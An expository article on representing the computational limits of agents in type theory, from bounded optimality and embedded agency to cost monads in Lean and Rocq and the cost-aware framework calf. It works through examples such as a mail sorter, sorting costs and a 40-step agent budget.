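# Representing the computational limits of agents in type theory

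## What is a bounded agent, and what does type theory offer for describing one?

A bounded agent is an agent whose reasoning must fit within a stated amount of time, memory or proof length. All people and computers are bounded agents, but most of the mathematics of rational choice describes agents without such limits because they are far easier to define. Type theory is a family of formal languages that use the same notation to write programs and to prove theorems about them. It began as a foundation for mathematics. Computer scientists later adopted it as a basis for programming languages, and some have extended it to describe the resources a program uses as well as what it computes. With that extension, a theorist can define a bounded agent exactly and have a computer check proofs about it. It is harder to determine whether the resulting description is any more accurate for an agent that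 is part of the world it reasons about.

### A mail sorter with a deadline

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, uses an automated mail sorter as its example. The machine scans the address on each envelope and routes the envelope to a bin. It jams if the next envelope arrives before it has routed or rejected the current one.

Suppose the machine has three rules for choosing a bin, with figures from a worked example by Russell and Subramanian. Rule A takes 2 seconds and its choices are worth 0.2 on average, rule B takes 5 seconds and is worth 0.5, and rule C takes 7 seconds and is worth 0.7. If the next letter always comes after 6 seconds, rule C finishes too late, so the machine should run B alone. Russell and Subramanian prove that, with a known deadline, the best program is the single rule of highest quality that finishes in time.

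The calculation changes when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. A rule that needs t seconds finishes in time with probability 1 − t/10, so A alone is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, B alone 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and C alone 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running A, then B, then C is also worth 0.25, because C would finish at 14 seconds, too late to contribute.

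The usual model of an agent leaves out this arithmetic. It describes the agent as a function from histories of observations to actions, and it defines the perfectly rational agent as the function with the highest expected value among all such functions. For the sorter, that function assigns the best bin the moment the scan is complete. The definition doesn't depend on the machine, and on most machines no program behaves as the function prescribes. Russell and Subramanian therefore distinguish computable functions from feasible ones. A function is computable if some program eventually returns its output, and it is feasible on a given machine if some program running on that machine returns the output on time. They define a bounded-optimal agent as the program with the highest expected value among those the machine can run.

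### Five idealisations

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to argue against the idealised agent, which is defined by simplifying assumptions that no real agent satisfies. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy is an embedded agent. She is part of the world she is trying to affect, is smaller than it, is made of the same stuff, and uses its resources to reason about it. The formal counterpart of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable model of an agent that considers every computable environment, weights the simpler ones more heavily, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

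Models of this kind make five idealised assumptions. Demski and Garrabrant object mainly to the assumptions that the agent is logically omniscient and has a complete model of the world, while Russell and Subramanian object to the assumption that thinking uses no resources and takes no time.

1. The agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs at once. Anyone who had learned the rules of chess would already know whether White can force a win.
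2. Deliberation costs nothing. A client could keep a taxi waiting all afternoon while choosing between two addresses, and pay no more for it.
3. The world waits while the agent thinks. A chess program that searches every line to the end finds the right move for a game it has already lost on time.
4. The agent can hold a complete model of itself and its world. A sorter with a full model of the mail hall would need, for the part of the hall that is the sorter, a model as big as the sorter.
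5. Results hold only "in the limit". A proof that the sorter's error rate eventually falls to its minimum is compatible with a billion misrouted letters first.

The assumption about logic, which philosophers call logical omniscience, is built into ordinary probability theory. A probability distribution gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should already know which action it is about to choose. The assumption that deliberation takes no time is also hard to give up. The statistician I. J. Good proposed that an agent weigh the time further thought would take against its likely benefit, but this weighing takes time too, and Russell and Subramanian note that it is often a harder problem than the original decision. They therefore move the optimisation out of the agent and into the choice of its program.

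The results for AIXI are fairly representative of results in the limit. One theorem shows that a variant of AIXI that partly randomises its actions is asymptotically optimal. The theorem also assumes that the agent's initial hypotheses include the true environment, which an agent smaller than its world has no reason to expect.

All models simplify, and a theorist can fairly say that a model of an unbounded agent was never meant to be run. Demski and Garrabrant agree, but they object to AIXI because it leaves out the phenomenon they want to understand. An embedded agent has to solve problems that differ in kind from Alexei's, not just rougher versions of them. Game theory has an example in which a computational limit changes the answer. When two unbounded players play a fixed number of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma (a game in which each does better by defecting, though both do better if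 both cooperate), they defect in the only equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem of Neyman's about the same game played by finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists. Studying the unbounded players and then allowing for some error would not reveal this equilibrium.

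Demski and Garrabrant also give a practical motive. People want to build machines that solve problems as generally as humans do, and Demski and Garrabrant expect the approximation of an agent standing outside its world to break down as such machines get smarter. They do not claim that any one puzzle leads to any one failure. They also do not think that limits on reasoning are enough to turn Alexei into Emmy, because an agent without logical omniscience may still run into trouble from knowing its own action in advance. Any proposed model of a bounded agent therefore needs to be tested against each of the five assumptions separately.

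### Types, terms and proofs

In type theory every expression, or term, has a type. The number 3 has type Nat, the type of natural numbers, and a function that doubles a number has type Nat → Nat. A program called a type checker rejects any term that applies a function to an argument of the wrong type, such as the doubling function applied to a piece of text. The agent function of the usual model corresponds to a term of type History → Action.

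The version of type theory that matters most for bounded agents is dependent type theory, which goes back to the logician Per Martin-Löf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Type Theory* (2016) describes it as a functional programming language with the unusual property that all its programs terminate. Every function is total, meaning that it returns a result for every input of the right type. The logic requires this because types also serve as propositions, and a program that ran forever could be given any type, so it would count as a proof of anything.

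Totality guarantees that an agent eventually chooses an action, but not that it chooses in time. A sorter of type History → Action produces a bin for every letter, but it may not do so until after the machine has stopped working. Russell and Subramanian call an agent with only this guarantee "calculatively rational", and they note that such a chess program might take 10^50 times too long to choose its move.

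The theory is dependent because a type may contain values. The manual of the proof assistant Lean, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, gives the example of Vector α n, the type of lists of exactly n elements of type α. Here n is an ordinary value that appears inside the type. The theory also has dependent functions, where the type of the output varies with the input, and dependent pairs, where the type of the second component varies with the first.

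These ingredients are enough for logic if we treat a proposition as the type of its proofs, so that proving it means constructing a term of that type. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the claim that there are arbitrarily large primes. This claim becomes the type of functions that take a number m and return a number n, together with a proof that m < n and a proof that n is prime. A proof of the claim is therefore also a program for finding larger primes.

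The same device can express a limit on total run time. For a limit of 6, each pair in the type consists of a sequence s of the sorter's rules and a proof that the run times in s add up to at most 6. The sequence containing only B can appear in such a pair, because its run time is 5 and 5 ≤ 6 has a proof. The sequence containing only C and the sequence A followed by B cannot, because both have a total run time of 7 and 7 ≤ 6 has no proof.

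A proof assistant is a program that checks such terms. Lean, Agda and Rocq (known until recently as Coq) all use some version of dependent type theory, and mathematicians have used Rocq to check proofs as long as that of the Four Colour Theorem. The user may write a proof by hand or leave much of it to automatic search. *Introduction to Lean* (Naskręcki, 2026) explains that this choice does not affect how far the result can be trusted, since only a small type-checking core, the kernel, has to be correct. The kernel confirms that the term has the type the user stated, but it cannot confirm that the type captures what the user had in mind. If rule B really takes 8 seconds and someone has entered 5, the kernel will still accept a valid proof, even though it describes a sorter with the wrong timing.

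### What counts as a cost

That risk points to a gap in the theory. Atkey (2024), in *Polynomial Time and Dependent Types*, observes that ordinary type theory describes a program's inputs and outputs but not the resources it consumes while running. The modeller supplied the 5 seconds in the sorter's type rather than deriving them from the rule itself.

A cost model specifies which operations count towards an agent's total and how much each one adds. The choice of model can change which program is best. If the model counts seconds, C and the sequence A, B both take 7. If it counts one unit for each rule the sorter runs, C takes 1 and the sequence takes 2, so with a budget (the upper limit on the agent's total) of one unit, C becomes the best program available. A cost model may also count memory cells or, for an agent that looks for proofs, the symbols in a proof.

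Atkey lists the ways to bring costs into type theory. A modeller can define a second programming language inside the theory and reason about how its programs run, or treat cost counting as something a program does alongside its main computation. Atkey regards the costs in both approaches as being for display, since neither measures what the theory's own programs consume. He instead restricts the typing rules so that every program they allow runs within a certain class of time bounds.

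The class he chooses is polynomial time. A program runs in polynomial time if there is one fixed polynomial p such that, on every input of length n, it finishes within p(n) steps. Theorists commonly use this as their stand-in for "feasible", and the choice of polynomials can look arbitrary. Atkey derives it from three assumptions:

- going once through the whole input is feasible;
- doing one feasible computation after another is feasible;
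- doing a feasible computation once for every element of the input is feasible.

The last assumption raises the degree. One pass over n items takes about n steps, a pass for every item takes about n², and nesting another pass inside that takes about n³. For an input of length 100, n³ is a million steps, whereas a program that tries every subset of the input needs 2^100, or about 10^30.

Polynomial time is a much looser limit than the sorter's 6 seconds. The polynomial may be n^100 or have an enormous constant. The definition also restricts only how running time grows as inputs get longer, so it rules out nothing for any single letter, which every terminating program finishes in some fixed number of steps. A polynomial-time agent therefore gives up free deliberation in one sense but keeps much of the fifth idealisation.

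### The agent's resources and the modeller's

What an agent can compute within its budget is separate from what a modeller with no such limit can prove about the agent. The theorem that B is the best program for a 6-second deadline covers every program the sorter could run. Russell and Subramanian did not have to prove it in 6 seconds, and the sorter does not have to know it.

The gap between the two can be very wide. Russell and Subramanian imagine a chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2^26 bits, so the memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs. One or more of these will have the best expected score under tournament conditions. By definition, such a program runs on the machine and plays in time, so it respects the agent's limits. The designer still has to find it, and Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot yet say which program it is.

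Atkey's system builds the separation into its typing rules. One part is for specifications and allows all of ordinary type theory, with no limit on computation. The other is for the programs that will run, and its rules guarantee that they take polynomial time. For example, one can write a polynomial-time program that sorts a list and prove that its output is sorted, without the proof counting toward the program's time bound.

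The separation needs more care for embedded agents. The modeller, looking at the problem from outside, sees the agent's action as an input to the world. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the agent cannot observe this relationship from its own position, so a solution that is obvious to the modeller may not help the agent. The two viewpoints are closest when the agent is itself a prover. For example, an agent might search for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate, in a formal system that can represent its own sentences and proofs as data. The modeller may establish that the opponent will cooperate by an argument longer than k symbols. The agent could follow every step of that argument, but it will never reach the end because its search is limited to k symbols.

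## How can running time be recorded when equal functions can have different costs?

Function extensionality is the principle that two functions are equal if they have equal outputs on all inputs. It is a theorem in Lean, and users of Rocq can assume it without contradiction. Under this principle, no operation within type theory can take a function and return the number of steps it needs, because the operation would have to return the same number for equal functions, even if one takes more steps than the other. A modeller who wants to record how many steps an agent's thinking takes therefore has to make the step count part of what the agent's program returns.

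### Two sorting methods, one function

Insertion sort and merge sort both put a list of numbers into increasing order. Insertion sort inserts each element in turn into its place in a growing sorted list. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the results. In type theory, both are terms of type List Nat → List Nat, and a contradiction follows in five steps.

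1. Each function returns its input rearranged in increasing order.
2. A list of natural numbers has only one such rearrangement, so the two functions have the same output on every input.
3. By function extensionality, insertion sort and merge sort are equal.
4. Equal terms can replace each other in any expression, so every operation on functions returns the same value for both.
5. On the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, merge sort makes 12 comparisons, and insertion sort makes 28 if it looks for each element's place from the large end. An operation that returned the number of comparisons would give 28 = 12, which is false.

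The same problem arises in a theory that does not prove function extensionality. Forster (2020), in *Church's thesis and related axioms in Coq's type theory*, notes that Rocq's type theory is one example, but that it stays consistent when the principle is added as an axiom. If someone defined a step-counting operation in plain Rocq and proved that it returns 28 for one sort and 12 for the other, the definition and proof would still be valid after the axiom was added, and the same contradiction would follow. So nobody can define such an operation in plain Rocq either.

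As with sorting functions, two agents of type History → Action are equal if they choose the same action for each history, even if one takes a second to choose and the other takes a year.

A weaker statement about time is compatible with treating insertion sort and merge sort as equal functions. "Some program computes this function within n² steps" is true of one exactly when it is true of the other. Such a statement describes how hard the problem is, which is what complexity theory studies. It doesn't describe how long a bounded agent takes, because the agent may be running a slower program than the best one.

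### Assigning source code to functions

If every function came with its source code, a modeller could run the code and count the steps. But function extensionality makes the two sorts equal, so they would have to come with the same code. That requirement alone could be met by always choosing the code for merge sort, but a stronger result rules out even this kind of assignment.

Church's thesis is the axiom that for every function f from natural numbers to natural numbers, some program computes f. We write c ~ f when program number c, on every input x, stops after some number of steps with output f(x). Type theory can express "every f has a c with c ~ f" using either ordinary existence, written ∃, or a dependent pair, written Σ. Only the Σ version assigns source code to functions, because a proof of it is a function G that takes any f and returns a particular c together with a proof that c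 ~ f.

Forster gives a machine-checked proof that G and function extensionality together are contradictory in Rocq's type theory. The proof does not need classical logic, a principle of choice or any other axiom. It is as follows, where z is the function that is 0 everywhere.

1. Define a test that takes a function f and returns "true" if G gives f and z the same program number, and "false" otherwise.
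2. If the test returns "true", one program computes both f and z. A program has at most one output for each input, so f is 0 everywhere.
3. If f is 0 everywhere, then f = z by function extensionality. G therefore gives both the same number, and the test returns "true".
4. The test thus decides, for any f at all, whether f is 0 everywhere. This is too much. For a program p, let f(n) be 1 if p has stopped within n steps when run on its own number, and 0 otherwise. This f is 0 everywhere exactly when p never stops, so the test would solve a version of the halting problem. By assumption some program computes the solution, and Turing showed that no program can.

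Only step 3 uses extensionality. Forster credits the observation to Troelstra and van Dalen's *Constructivism in Mathematics* (1988). *Univalent polymorphism* (2018) relates it to the classical theorem that extensionality and the axiom of choice together refute Church's thesis in arithmetic with functions of higher type.

The conflict disappears if we give up either hypothesis. If we replace Σ with ∃, a proof guarantees that a program exists but does not supply it for use in further computation. Swan and Uemura (2019), in *On Church's Thesis in Cubical Assemblies*, prove that this version is consistent with univalence, a principle of homotopy type theory that implies function extensionality. However, a suitable axiom of choice turns the ∃ back into a Σ, and Forster shows that the contradiction then returns. Alternatively, we can keep G and give up function extensionality. *'Upon This Quote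 I Will Build My Church Thesis'* extends Martin-Löf's theory so that every function from numbers to numbers has a code that one can compute, and proves the extended theory consistent. By the argument above, function extensionality must fail in that theory.

Most work on running time takes neither route. It keeps extensionality, leaves functions without source code, and changes what the functions return.

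### Pairing each result with its cost

A cost monad is a type of computations that return a result together with a recorded cost, where the costs of successive computations add up. Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *CSLib*, define one for Lean as part of a planned library of computer science. Their type TimeM α consists of pairs. The component called ret is the result, of type α, and the component called time is a natural number. Programs use three operations to build such pairs:

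- pure a is the pair (a, 0), a result that costs nothing;
- tick c is a pair with cost c and a placeholder for a result, so it adds to the cost and changes nothing else;
- bind m f performs the computation m, passes its result to f, and returns f's result with the sum of the two costs.

The additive law is the equation

time(bind m f) = time(m) + time(f(ret(m))).

Lean accepts it by unfolding the definition of bind. The cost of the second computation can depend on the result of the first, which is needed to model an agent that thinks longer about harder cases.

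This removes the obstacle while keeping extensionality. When each comparison adds a tick, the two sorting methods become functions of type List Nat → TimeM (List Nat). On the list from 8 down to 1, they return the same sorted list but with costs of 28 and 12, so they are different functions. The functions that return only the ret component are still equal, and a proof that one sorts correctly still applies to the other.

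The merge sort of Barrett and colleagues records a tick only when the merging step compares the first elements of two sorted lists. They state theorems that the result is a sorted rearrangement of the input and that sorting a list of length n takes at most n × ⌈log₂ n⌉ ticks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The bound follows by induction. Merging lists with n elements in total takes at most n − 1 ticks, because each comparison places one element and the last element needs none. By the induction hypothesis, sorting the two halves takes at most n × (⌈log₂ n⌉ − 1) ticks in total, and adding n − 1 keeps the sum below n × ⌈log₂ n⌉. For eight elements, the bound is 24 and the true worst case is 17.

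### An agent with a budget of 40 steps

Take an agent that has to pick one of m candidate actions. Scoring an action costs 5 steps, and comparing its score with the best so far costs 1. In Lean, with value for the function that computes an action's score, the agent can look like this:

```
def score (a : Action) : TimeM Nat := do
  tick 5
  return value a

def keepBest (b : Action) (v : Nat) : List Action → TimeM Action
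  | [] => return b
  | a :: rest => do
      let w ← score a
      tick 1
      if v < w then keepBest a w rest else keepBest b v rest

def choose (a : Action) (rest : List Action) : TimeM Action := do
  let v ← score a
  keepBest a v rest
```

The arrows stand for bind. keepBest carries the best action found so far, b, and its score, v. If no candidates remain, it returns b at no cost. Otherwise it takes 5 steps to score the next candidate and 1 to compare scores, and both branches continue with one fewer candidate. By induction, its cost on k remaining candidates is 6k. The agent first scores one action in 5 steps, which leaves m − 1 candidates, so its total cost is 5 + 6(m − 1) = 6m − 1.

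With a budget of 40, six actions cost 35 and fit. Seven cost 41 and do not.

"The agent is within budget" can then be expressed as a type, built in the same way as the type for the sorter's deadline. Let Within 40 be the type of pairs containing a computation c : TimeM Action and a proof that time(c) ≤ 40. The agent's computation can be paired with such a proof when there are six candidates, but not when there are seven.

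A claim about the agent on every occasion needs a function type, so the modeller has to decide how to handle long lists. Even leaving aside the empty list, the function choose cannot have a version of type List Action → Within 40, because it exceeds 40 on lists of seven actions. The modeller can restrict the input to lists of exactly six actions, using the type Vector Action 6, but whoever supplies the list must then ensure that it has six. Alternatively, the modeller can change the agent so that it scores the first six actions and ignores the rest. The new agent's running time is at most 35 on every list, so it can have the type List Action → Within 40, but it will sometimes miss the best action. An agent whose world does not limit it to six options needs a remedy of the second kind.

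For the mail sorter, the modeller supplied the total run time of each rule. Here the total follows from the structure of the program, and the type checker confirms the arithmetic. The modeller still supplies the 5 and the 1.

### Putting the count into the type

TimeM stores the cost as ordinary data alongside the result. The program therefore spends real time adding up costs, and the recorded total leaves that time out. The program can also read its recorded cost and act on it, a difficulty that cost-aware type theories address.

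Two earlier libraries attach the cost more closely to types. One is Danielsson's 2008 Agda library. Barthe (2026), in the survey of machine-checked proofs *Formalization of Security*, lists it among the general tools for reasoning about cost and describes it as made for the time complexity of purely functional data structures. McCarthy, Fetscher and colleagues present the other in *A Coq Library For Internal Verification of Running-Times*. They say that Danielsson's library requires programmers to build invariants into their data types, whereas theirs works with plain data types, puts the invariants in the specification, and leaves no trace of the cost accounting in the program that finally runs.

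They achieve this with a type C A P, where A is the type of the result and P is a property that relates a result to a number of steps. A term of this type is a result a together with a proof that P a n holds for some number n. The number appears only inside the proof, and Rocq erases proofs when it translates a program into OCaml to run it.

For the action-scoring agent with m candidates, the property would be n = 6m − 1, perhaps together with the claim that a has the highest score. The budget version would be n ≤ 40.

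Because the cost is not available as data, bind cannot add two costs together. McCarthy and colleagues try several versions before reaching one that is both correct and usable. The first loses the cost of the first computation. The second requires the next computation to meet the overall specification whatever the first one cost. No program can meet a budget under that condition, since the first computation might have cost a million. The version they adopt requires this only for the costs that the first computation's own property allows. If scoring an action has the property "n = 5", the rest of the program must meet the specification with 5 added to its own count. If the property is only "n ≤ 5", the rest must meet it with each number from 0 to 5 added.

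Their main example is insertion into a Braun tree, a binary tree in which every node's left branch has either as many elements as its right branch or one more. If each call counts as one step, insertion into a tree of n elements takes exactly ⌊log₂(n + 1)⌋ + 1 steps. They also verify the running times of red-black trees, merge sort, insertion sort and addition of large numbers, among others.

### Uncounted work

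Both kinds of monad record what the program declares through its ticks. They do not observe the program running. Consider a second agent whose entire body is

return (bestOf candidates),

where bestOf is an ordinary function that scores all the candidates and picks the best. This agent returns the same action as choose, or an equally good one, and its recorded cost is 0. The type Within 40 accepts it with seven candidates, or seven million. Lean's kernel has made no mistake, because 0 ≤ 40 is true and the recorded cost really is 0.

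The honest version has the same weakness on a smaller scale. The function `score` records 5 steps and then evaluates `value a`, which is pure, meaning it lies outside the cost monad. Even if `value` simulates an entire chess game, `score` still records only 5 steps.

A modeller may deliberately leave an operation without a cost. In the merge sort of Barrett and colleagues, measuring the list and cutting it in half have no cost, although a computer has to walk along the list to do either. Their cost model counts only comparisons, a common choice for sorting, and they regard the freedom to try different cost models as an advantage of placing ticks by hand. But the type is the same whether the modeller left an operation out on purpose or forgot it.

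The libraries differ in how they handle this. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a user may put ticks in the wrong places, and they plan to add heavier methods based on explicit machine models. They start with the monad because it is light and can already be used to prove many interesting bounds.

The definition of C A P does not tie the number n to the running time, so a user with direct access to the type could prove any cost by choosing a convenient n. McCarthy and colleagues therefore treat the type as private to the module that defines it, and let programs build terms only through three operations: one that returns a result at cost 0, one that adds a charge, and bind. They also wrote a translator that inserts the charges into a program written without them. It follows Rosendahl's 1989 cost model, in which each function call, each use of a variable and each choice between cases costs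 one unit. Under this model, Braun tree insertion costs 9⌊log₂(n + 1)⌋ + 6. The 6 is the cost for the empty tree, where the program uses four variables, makes one call and distinguishes cases once.

Automatic insertion prevents forgotten ticks in the code it translates, but it does not add ticks inside functions written outside the monad. A call to bestOf would add one unit to the recorded time for the call and a few for its arguments, however long bestOf ran.

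Firsov (2026), in *Order Maintenance in Worst-Case Constant Time, Verified*, avoids using ordinary Lean functions with ticks because a list traversal hidden in a helper function would escape the count, and only someone reviewing the code could find it. Firsov writes the program as syntax for an interpreter that counts time for every instruction, which leaves 171 lines of Lean for a reader to check.

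The gap is a modest risk when the claim is an upper bound on one program that a person has read, comparable to the risk of a wrong figure in any engineering calculation. It is fatal to a claim about all programs. Barrett and colleagues note that their monad cannot directly prove that no algorithm solves a problem faster than some bound. In the sorting example, the function that sorts its input inside a pure expression has type List Nat → TimeM (List Nat) and a recorded running time of 0, so it refutes every lower bound above 0.

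Bounded optimality is a claim of this kind, since it compares an agent with every program the machine can run. Suppose a modeller defines the bounded-optimal agent as the best function of type `List Action → Within 40`. That type contains the agent that evaluates `bestOf` without recording any steps, so the best agent with a limit of 40 steps chooses as well as an agent with no step limit. The encoding therefore still allows deliberation that uses no steps, one of the idealisations it was supposed to remove. To avoid this, the modeller has to limit what an agent can compute without recording steps, for instance by hiding the function `value` and letting the agent learn scores only through requests that count as steps. Computer scientists call this a query model, and Barrett and colleagues plan to add one.

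### Randomised agents and expected cost

An agent that tosses coins may take a different amount of time on each run, even with the same input. *A Cost-Aware Probability Monad for Liquid Haskell* (Hetzenberger, Moser and Zuleger, 2026) extends the cost monad to programs that toss coins. Liquid Haskell is a checker for Haskell programs that lets a programmer attach logical conditions to types and passes the resulting proof obligations to an automatic solver.

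A computation in their monad is a finite list of outcomes, each with a value v, a cost c and a probability p. The expected cost is the sum of p × c over all outcomes. The type of each operation states how it affects this sum:

- a plain result has expected cost 0;
- tick c adds c to the cost of every outcome, and so adds c to the expected cost when the probabilities sum to 1;
- a coin that selects computation d with probability p and computation e otherwise has expected cost p × cost(d) + (1 − p) × cost(e);
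- bind adds the expected cost of the first computation to the average cost of what follows it, weighted by the probability of each intermediate result.

The rule for bind is the same additive law, but it uses an average instead of a single number. Because the rules are part of the types, the type checker can derive a program's expected cost from its parts.

How much of the proof this method automates depends on the mathematics. For meldable heaps, which are merged by choosing a branch at random at each level, the checker confirms that the expected number of steps in a merge is at most the sum of the logarithms of the two heaps' sizes. The user only has to supply some inequalities about logarithms. The development takes 68 lines, compared with 1,045 for an earlier one in a system called Tachis. Quicksort with a random pivot, which splits a list around a randomly chosen element and sorts the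 two parts, needed more work by hand. Hetzenberger and colleagues prove that on n distinct elements it makes exactly 2(n + 1)Hₙ − 4n comparisons on average, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Their proof takes 466 lines, compared with 295 for an existing proof in the proof assistant Isabelle.

The programmer still has to insert the ticks by hand. In the quicksort example, a single tick records n − 1 comparisons for splitting the list, and the splitting code itself contains no ticks. Hetzenberger and colleagues chose this to simplify the proof, and they note that their library also allows ticks inside the splitting code.

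A budget that covers the expected cost may be too small for some runs. For eight elements, the formula for quicksort gives an average of about 16.9 comparisons, slightly below merge sort's worst case of 17, but an unlucky sequence of pivots leads to 28. The worst run would therefore exceed a budget of 20, even though the average run fits within it.

The same thing happens to the action-scoring agent if it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to consider six candidates or seven. If the toss takes no steps, the agent's expected cost is (35 + 41)/2 = 38, so it satisfies the condition "expected cost at most 40" but exceeds 40 steps half the time. For an agent like the mail sorter, which jams when it is late, finishing early on one run does not make up for finishing late on the next. In general, an expected cost of 38 guarantees only that the chance of reaching 41 steps is at most 38/41, or about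 93%, by Markov's inequality. A modeller with a hard deadline should instead bound the probability of the outcomes that cost more than 40. The monad stores a separate cost for every outcome, so it holds the information needed for this, but the types of its operations track only averages.

Finite lists of outcomes also exclude some simple agents. For example, an agent that draws candidates at random until it finds an acceptable one, with a chance of one half each time, needs two draws on average. But the number of draws has no upper limit, so no finite list contains all the outcomes. To fit this agent into the monad, the modeller has to set a limit on the draws and decide what the agent does on reaching it.

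## How do cost-aware type theories separate what a program does from what it costs?

A plain cost monad stores a program's cost as a number next to its result, so any other program can read that number and act on it. Cost-aware type theories prevent this by making cost a basic feature of the language, which a modeller can prove theorems about but a program cannot inspect. *A cost-aware logical framework* (Niu, Sterling and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such theory, calf, and implemented it in Agda.

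### A program that reads its own cost

The following Lean program runs the action-scoring agent, which spends 5 steps on each score and 1 on each comparison. It then looks at the recorded cost and falls back on the first candidate if the cost is above 40:

```
def hasty (a : Action) (rest : List Action) : Action :=
  let m := choose a rest
  if m.time ≤ 40 then m.ret else a
```

With six candidates, the recorded cost is 35 and `hasty` returns the best action. With seven, the cost is 41 and `hasty` returns the first action. If the modeller decides that comparisons take too little computation to count and deletes the line `tick 1`, the recorded cost for seven candidates falls to 35, and `hasty` returns the best of the seven. Deleting the tick therefore changes what the agent does, although a tick should affect only the recorded cost.

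Niu and colleagues call programs that use a recorded cost in this way "exotic". They are possible because the cost monad is transparent, meaning that any program can take a computation apart as a pair. A program can also keep m.ret and discard m.time, which gives it the result of a long deliberation at a recorded cost of 0. Niu and colleagues point out that RTick, an earlier cost library for Liquid Haskell, has the same weakness and so cannot guarantee that programs accumulate cost as intended.

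### Values, computations and steps

Calf has two kinds of type. Value types contain finished data, such as numbers, lists and actions. Computation types contain programs that still have to run and may use up steps when they do. This division comes from Paul Blain Levy's call-by-push-value, a language design. If A is a value type, F(A) is the type of computations that return an element of A, so the action-scoring agent has type List Action → F(Action). Another operation, U, turns a computation type into a value type, so programs can pass around a computation without running it.

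Programs build computations from ret(a), bind(e; f) and step^c(e). The first two work like pure and bind in the cost monad, and step^c(e) adds c to the cost and continues as e. But calf never defines an element of F(A) as a pair, or as anything else. It only gives equations for the instructions, including these three:

- step^0(e) = e;
- step^c(step^d(e)) = step^(c+d)(e);
- bind(step^c(e); f) = step^c(bind(e; f)).

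The last equation moves the cost of the first computation to the front, where it can combine with later costs. For example, suppose a program scores an action in 5 steps, obtains the score v, and spends 1 more step before returning it. Then

bind(step^5(ret(v)); λw. step^1(ret(w))) = step^5(step^1(ret(v))) = step^6(ret(v)).

A computation e has cost c if e = step^c(ret(a)) for some value a. A modeller can state and prove this equation, but a program can only use e through instructions such as bind, and bind passes on the value a without the number c.

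In Calf, the user chooses what counts as a cost. The costs can form any cost monoid, meaning a collection with a zero and an addition in which adding the same cost to two different costs never makes them equal. The natural numbers are the usual choice. Niu and colleagues also use pairs of numbers to describe parallel programs. The first number is the work, or total cost, which affects the electricity bill. The second is the span, or the cost when independent parts run at the same time, which matters for an agent with a deadline. They prove that merge sort, with its two recursive calls in parallel, sorts n elements with work at most n⌈log₂ n⌉ and span at most 2n + ⌈log₂ n⌉. For 1,024 elements, the bounds are 10,240 comparisons for the work and 2,058 for the span.

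Calf still counts only the steps that someone has chosen to count. In their analysis of Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors, Niu and colleagues count only remainder operations, at one step each. An ordinary function that scores every candidate would add no steps in calf, just as it adds none in the cost monad. In one example, Niu and colleagues reduce the risk of leaving work uncounted by defining a list type that automatically adds a step for each element a program traverses. They use these lists to analyse a queue made of two lists. Removing one item from the queue can require a pass through a whole list, but they prove that k operations on an initially empty queue take at most 2k steps in total.

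### The behavioural phase

In calf, as in the cost monad, insertion sort and merge sort are different functions because they take different numbers of steps. A modeller also needs a way to say that they return the same output for every input.

To separate behaviour from cost, calf has a special proposition, beh, which the theory neither proves nor refutes. Its one axiom is that if beh holds, then step^c(e) = e for every cost c and computation e. Assuming beh therefore erases all the steps, so anything proved under that assumption is about behaviour alone. Proofs that assume beh are said to be in the behavioural phase, which Niu and colleagues originally called the extensional phase. They adapted the idea from programming languages with modules, where the code that runs may depend on the types fixed beforehand, but not vice versa.

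We can now give a short proof that the two sorts are equal. Let sort be the ordinary sorting function on values, and let l be a list of n numbers.

1. Insertion sort satisfies isort(l) = step^r(ret(sort(l))), where r depends on l and is at most n².
2. Merge sort satisfies msort(l) = step^s(ret(sort(l))), where s depends on l and is at most n lg n. (Here lg is the logarithm to base 2, rounded up.)
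3. Under the assumption beh, both right-hand sides become ret(sort(l)). The two functions agree on every list, so they are equal by function extensionality.

Outside the behavioural phase, the third step fails and the bounds remain meaningful. For the list from 8 down to 1, r is 28 and s is 12, within their respective bounds of 64 and 24. Function extensionality no longer implies the contradiction 28 = 12, because the two sorts are equal only under an assumption that removes both counts from the programs.

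### Why behaviour cannot depend on cost

Niu and colleagues prove that a program's behaviour cannot depend on the cost of its input, a property they call noninterference. They write ○B for the type of functions from proofs of beh to B. An element of ○B is, in effect, an element of B that exists only in the behavioural phase. The theorem is that every function f from F(A) to ○B satisfies f(step^c(e)) = f(e).

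1. Both f(step^c(e)) and f(e) are functions that take a proof of beh. By function extensionality, they are equal if they agree on every such proof.
2. Given a proof of beh, step^c(e) = e.
3. So f has the same input in both cases and must return the same output.

Function extensionality, the obstacle to measuring the cost of a plain function, does most of the work here.

The theorem still allows cost to depend on behaviour. For example, an agent may spend more steps on a position after judging it difficult.

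Noninterference stops programs from reading costs, but it does not by itself stop them from dropping costs. The 2021 version of calf had a type of pairs whose first component was a value and whose second was a computation, and the equation step^c((a, e)) = (a, step^c(e)) moved any cost into the second component. Li and Harper (2025), in *Canonicity for Cost-Aware Logical Framework via Synthetic Tait Computability*, point out that a program can take the first component and lose the cost. For example, if the action-scoring agent takes 35 steps to find the best action and puts it in such a pair, the first component is that action as a value, with no steps attached. Li and Harper removed this type of pair from their version of calf and left a safe replacement to future work.

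### Using a program as a cost bound

The bounds on the two sorts depend on numbers r and s that the list determines. The list does not determine the cost of randomised quicksort, which varies from run to run. *Decalf* (Grodin, Sterling and colleagues, 2023) extends calf to such programs by comparing them directly with other programs.

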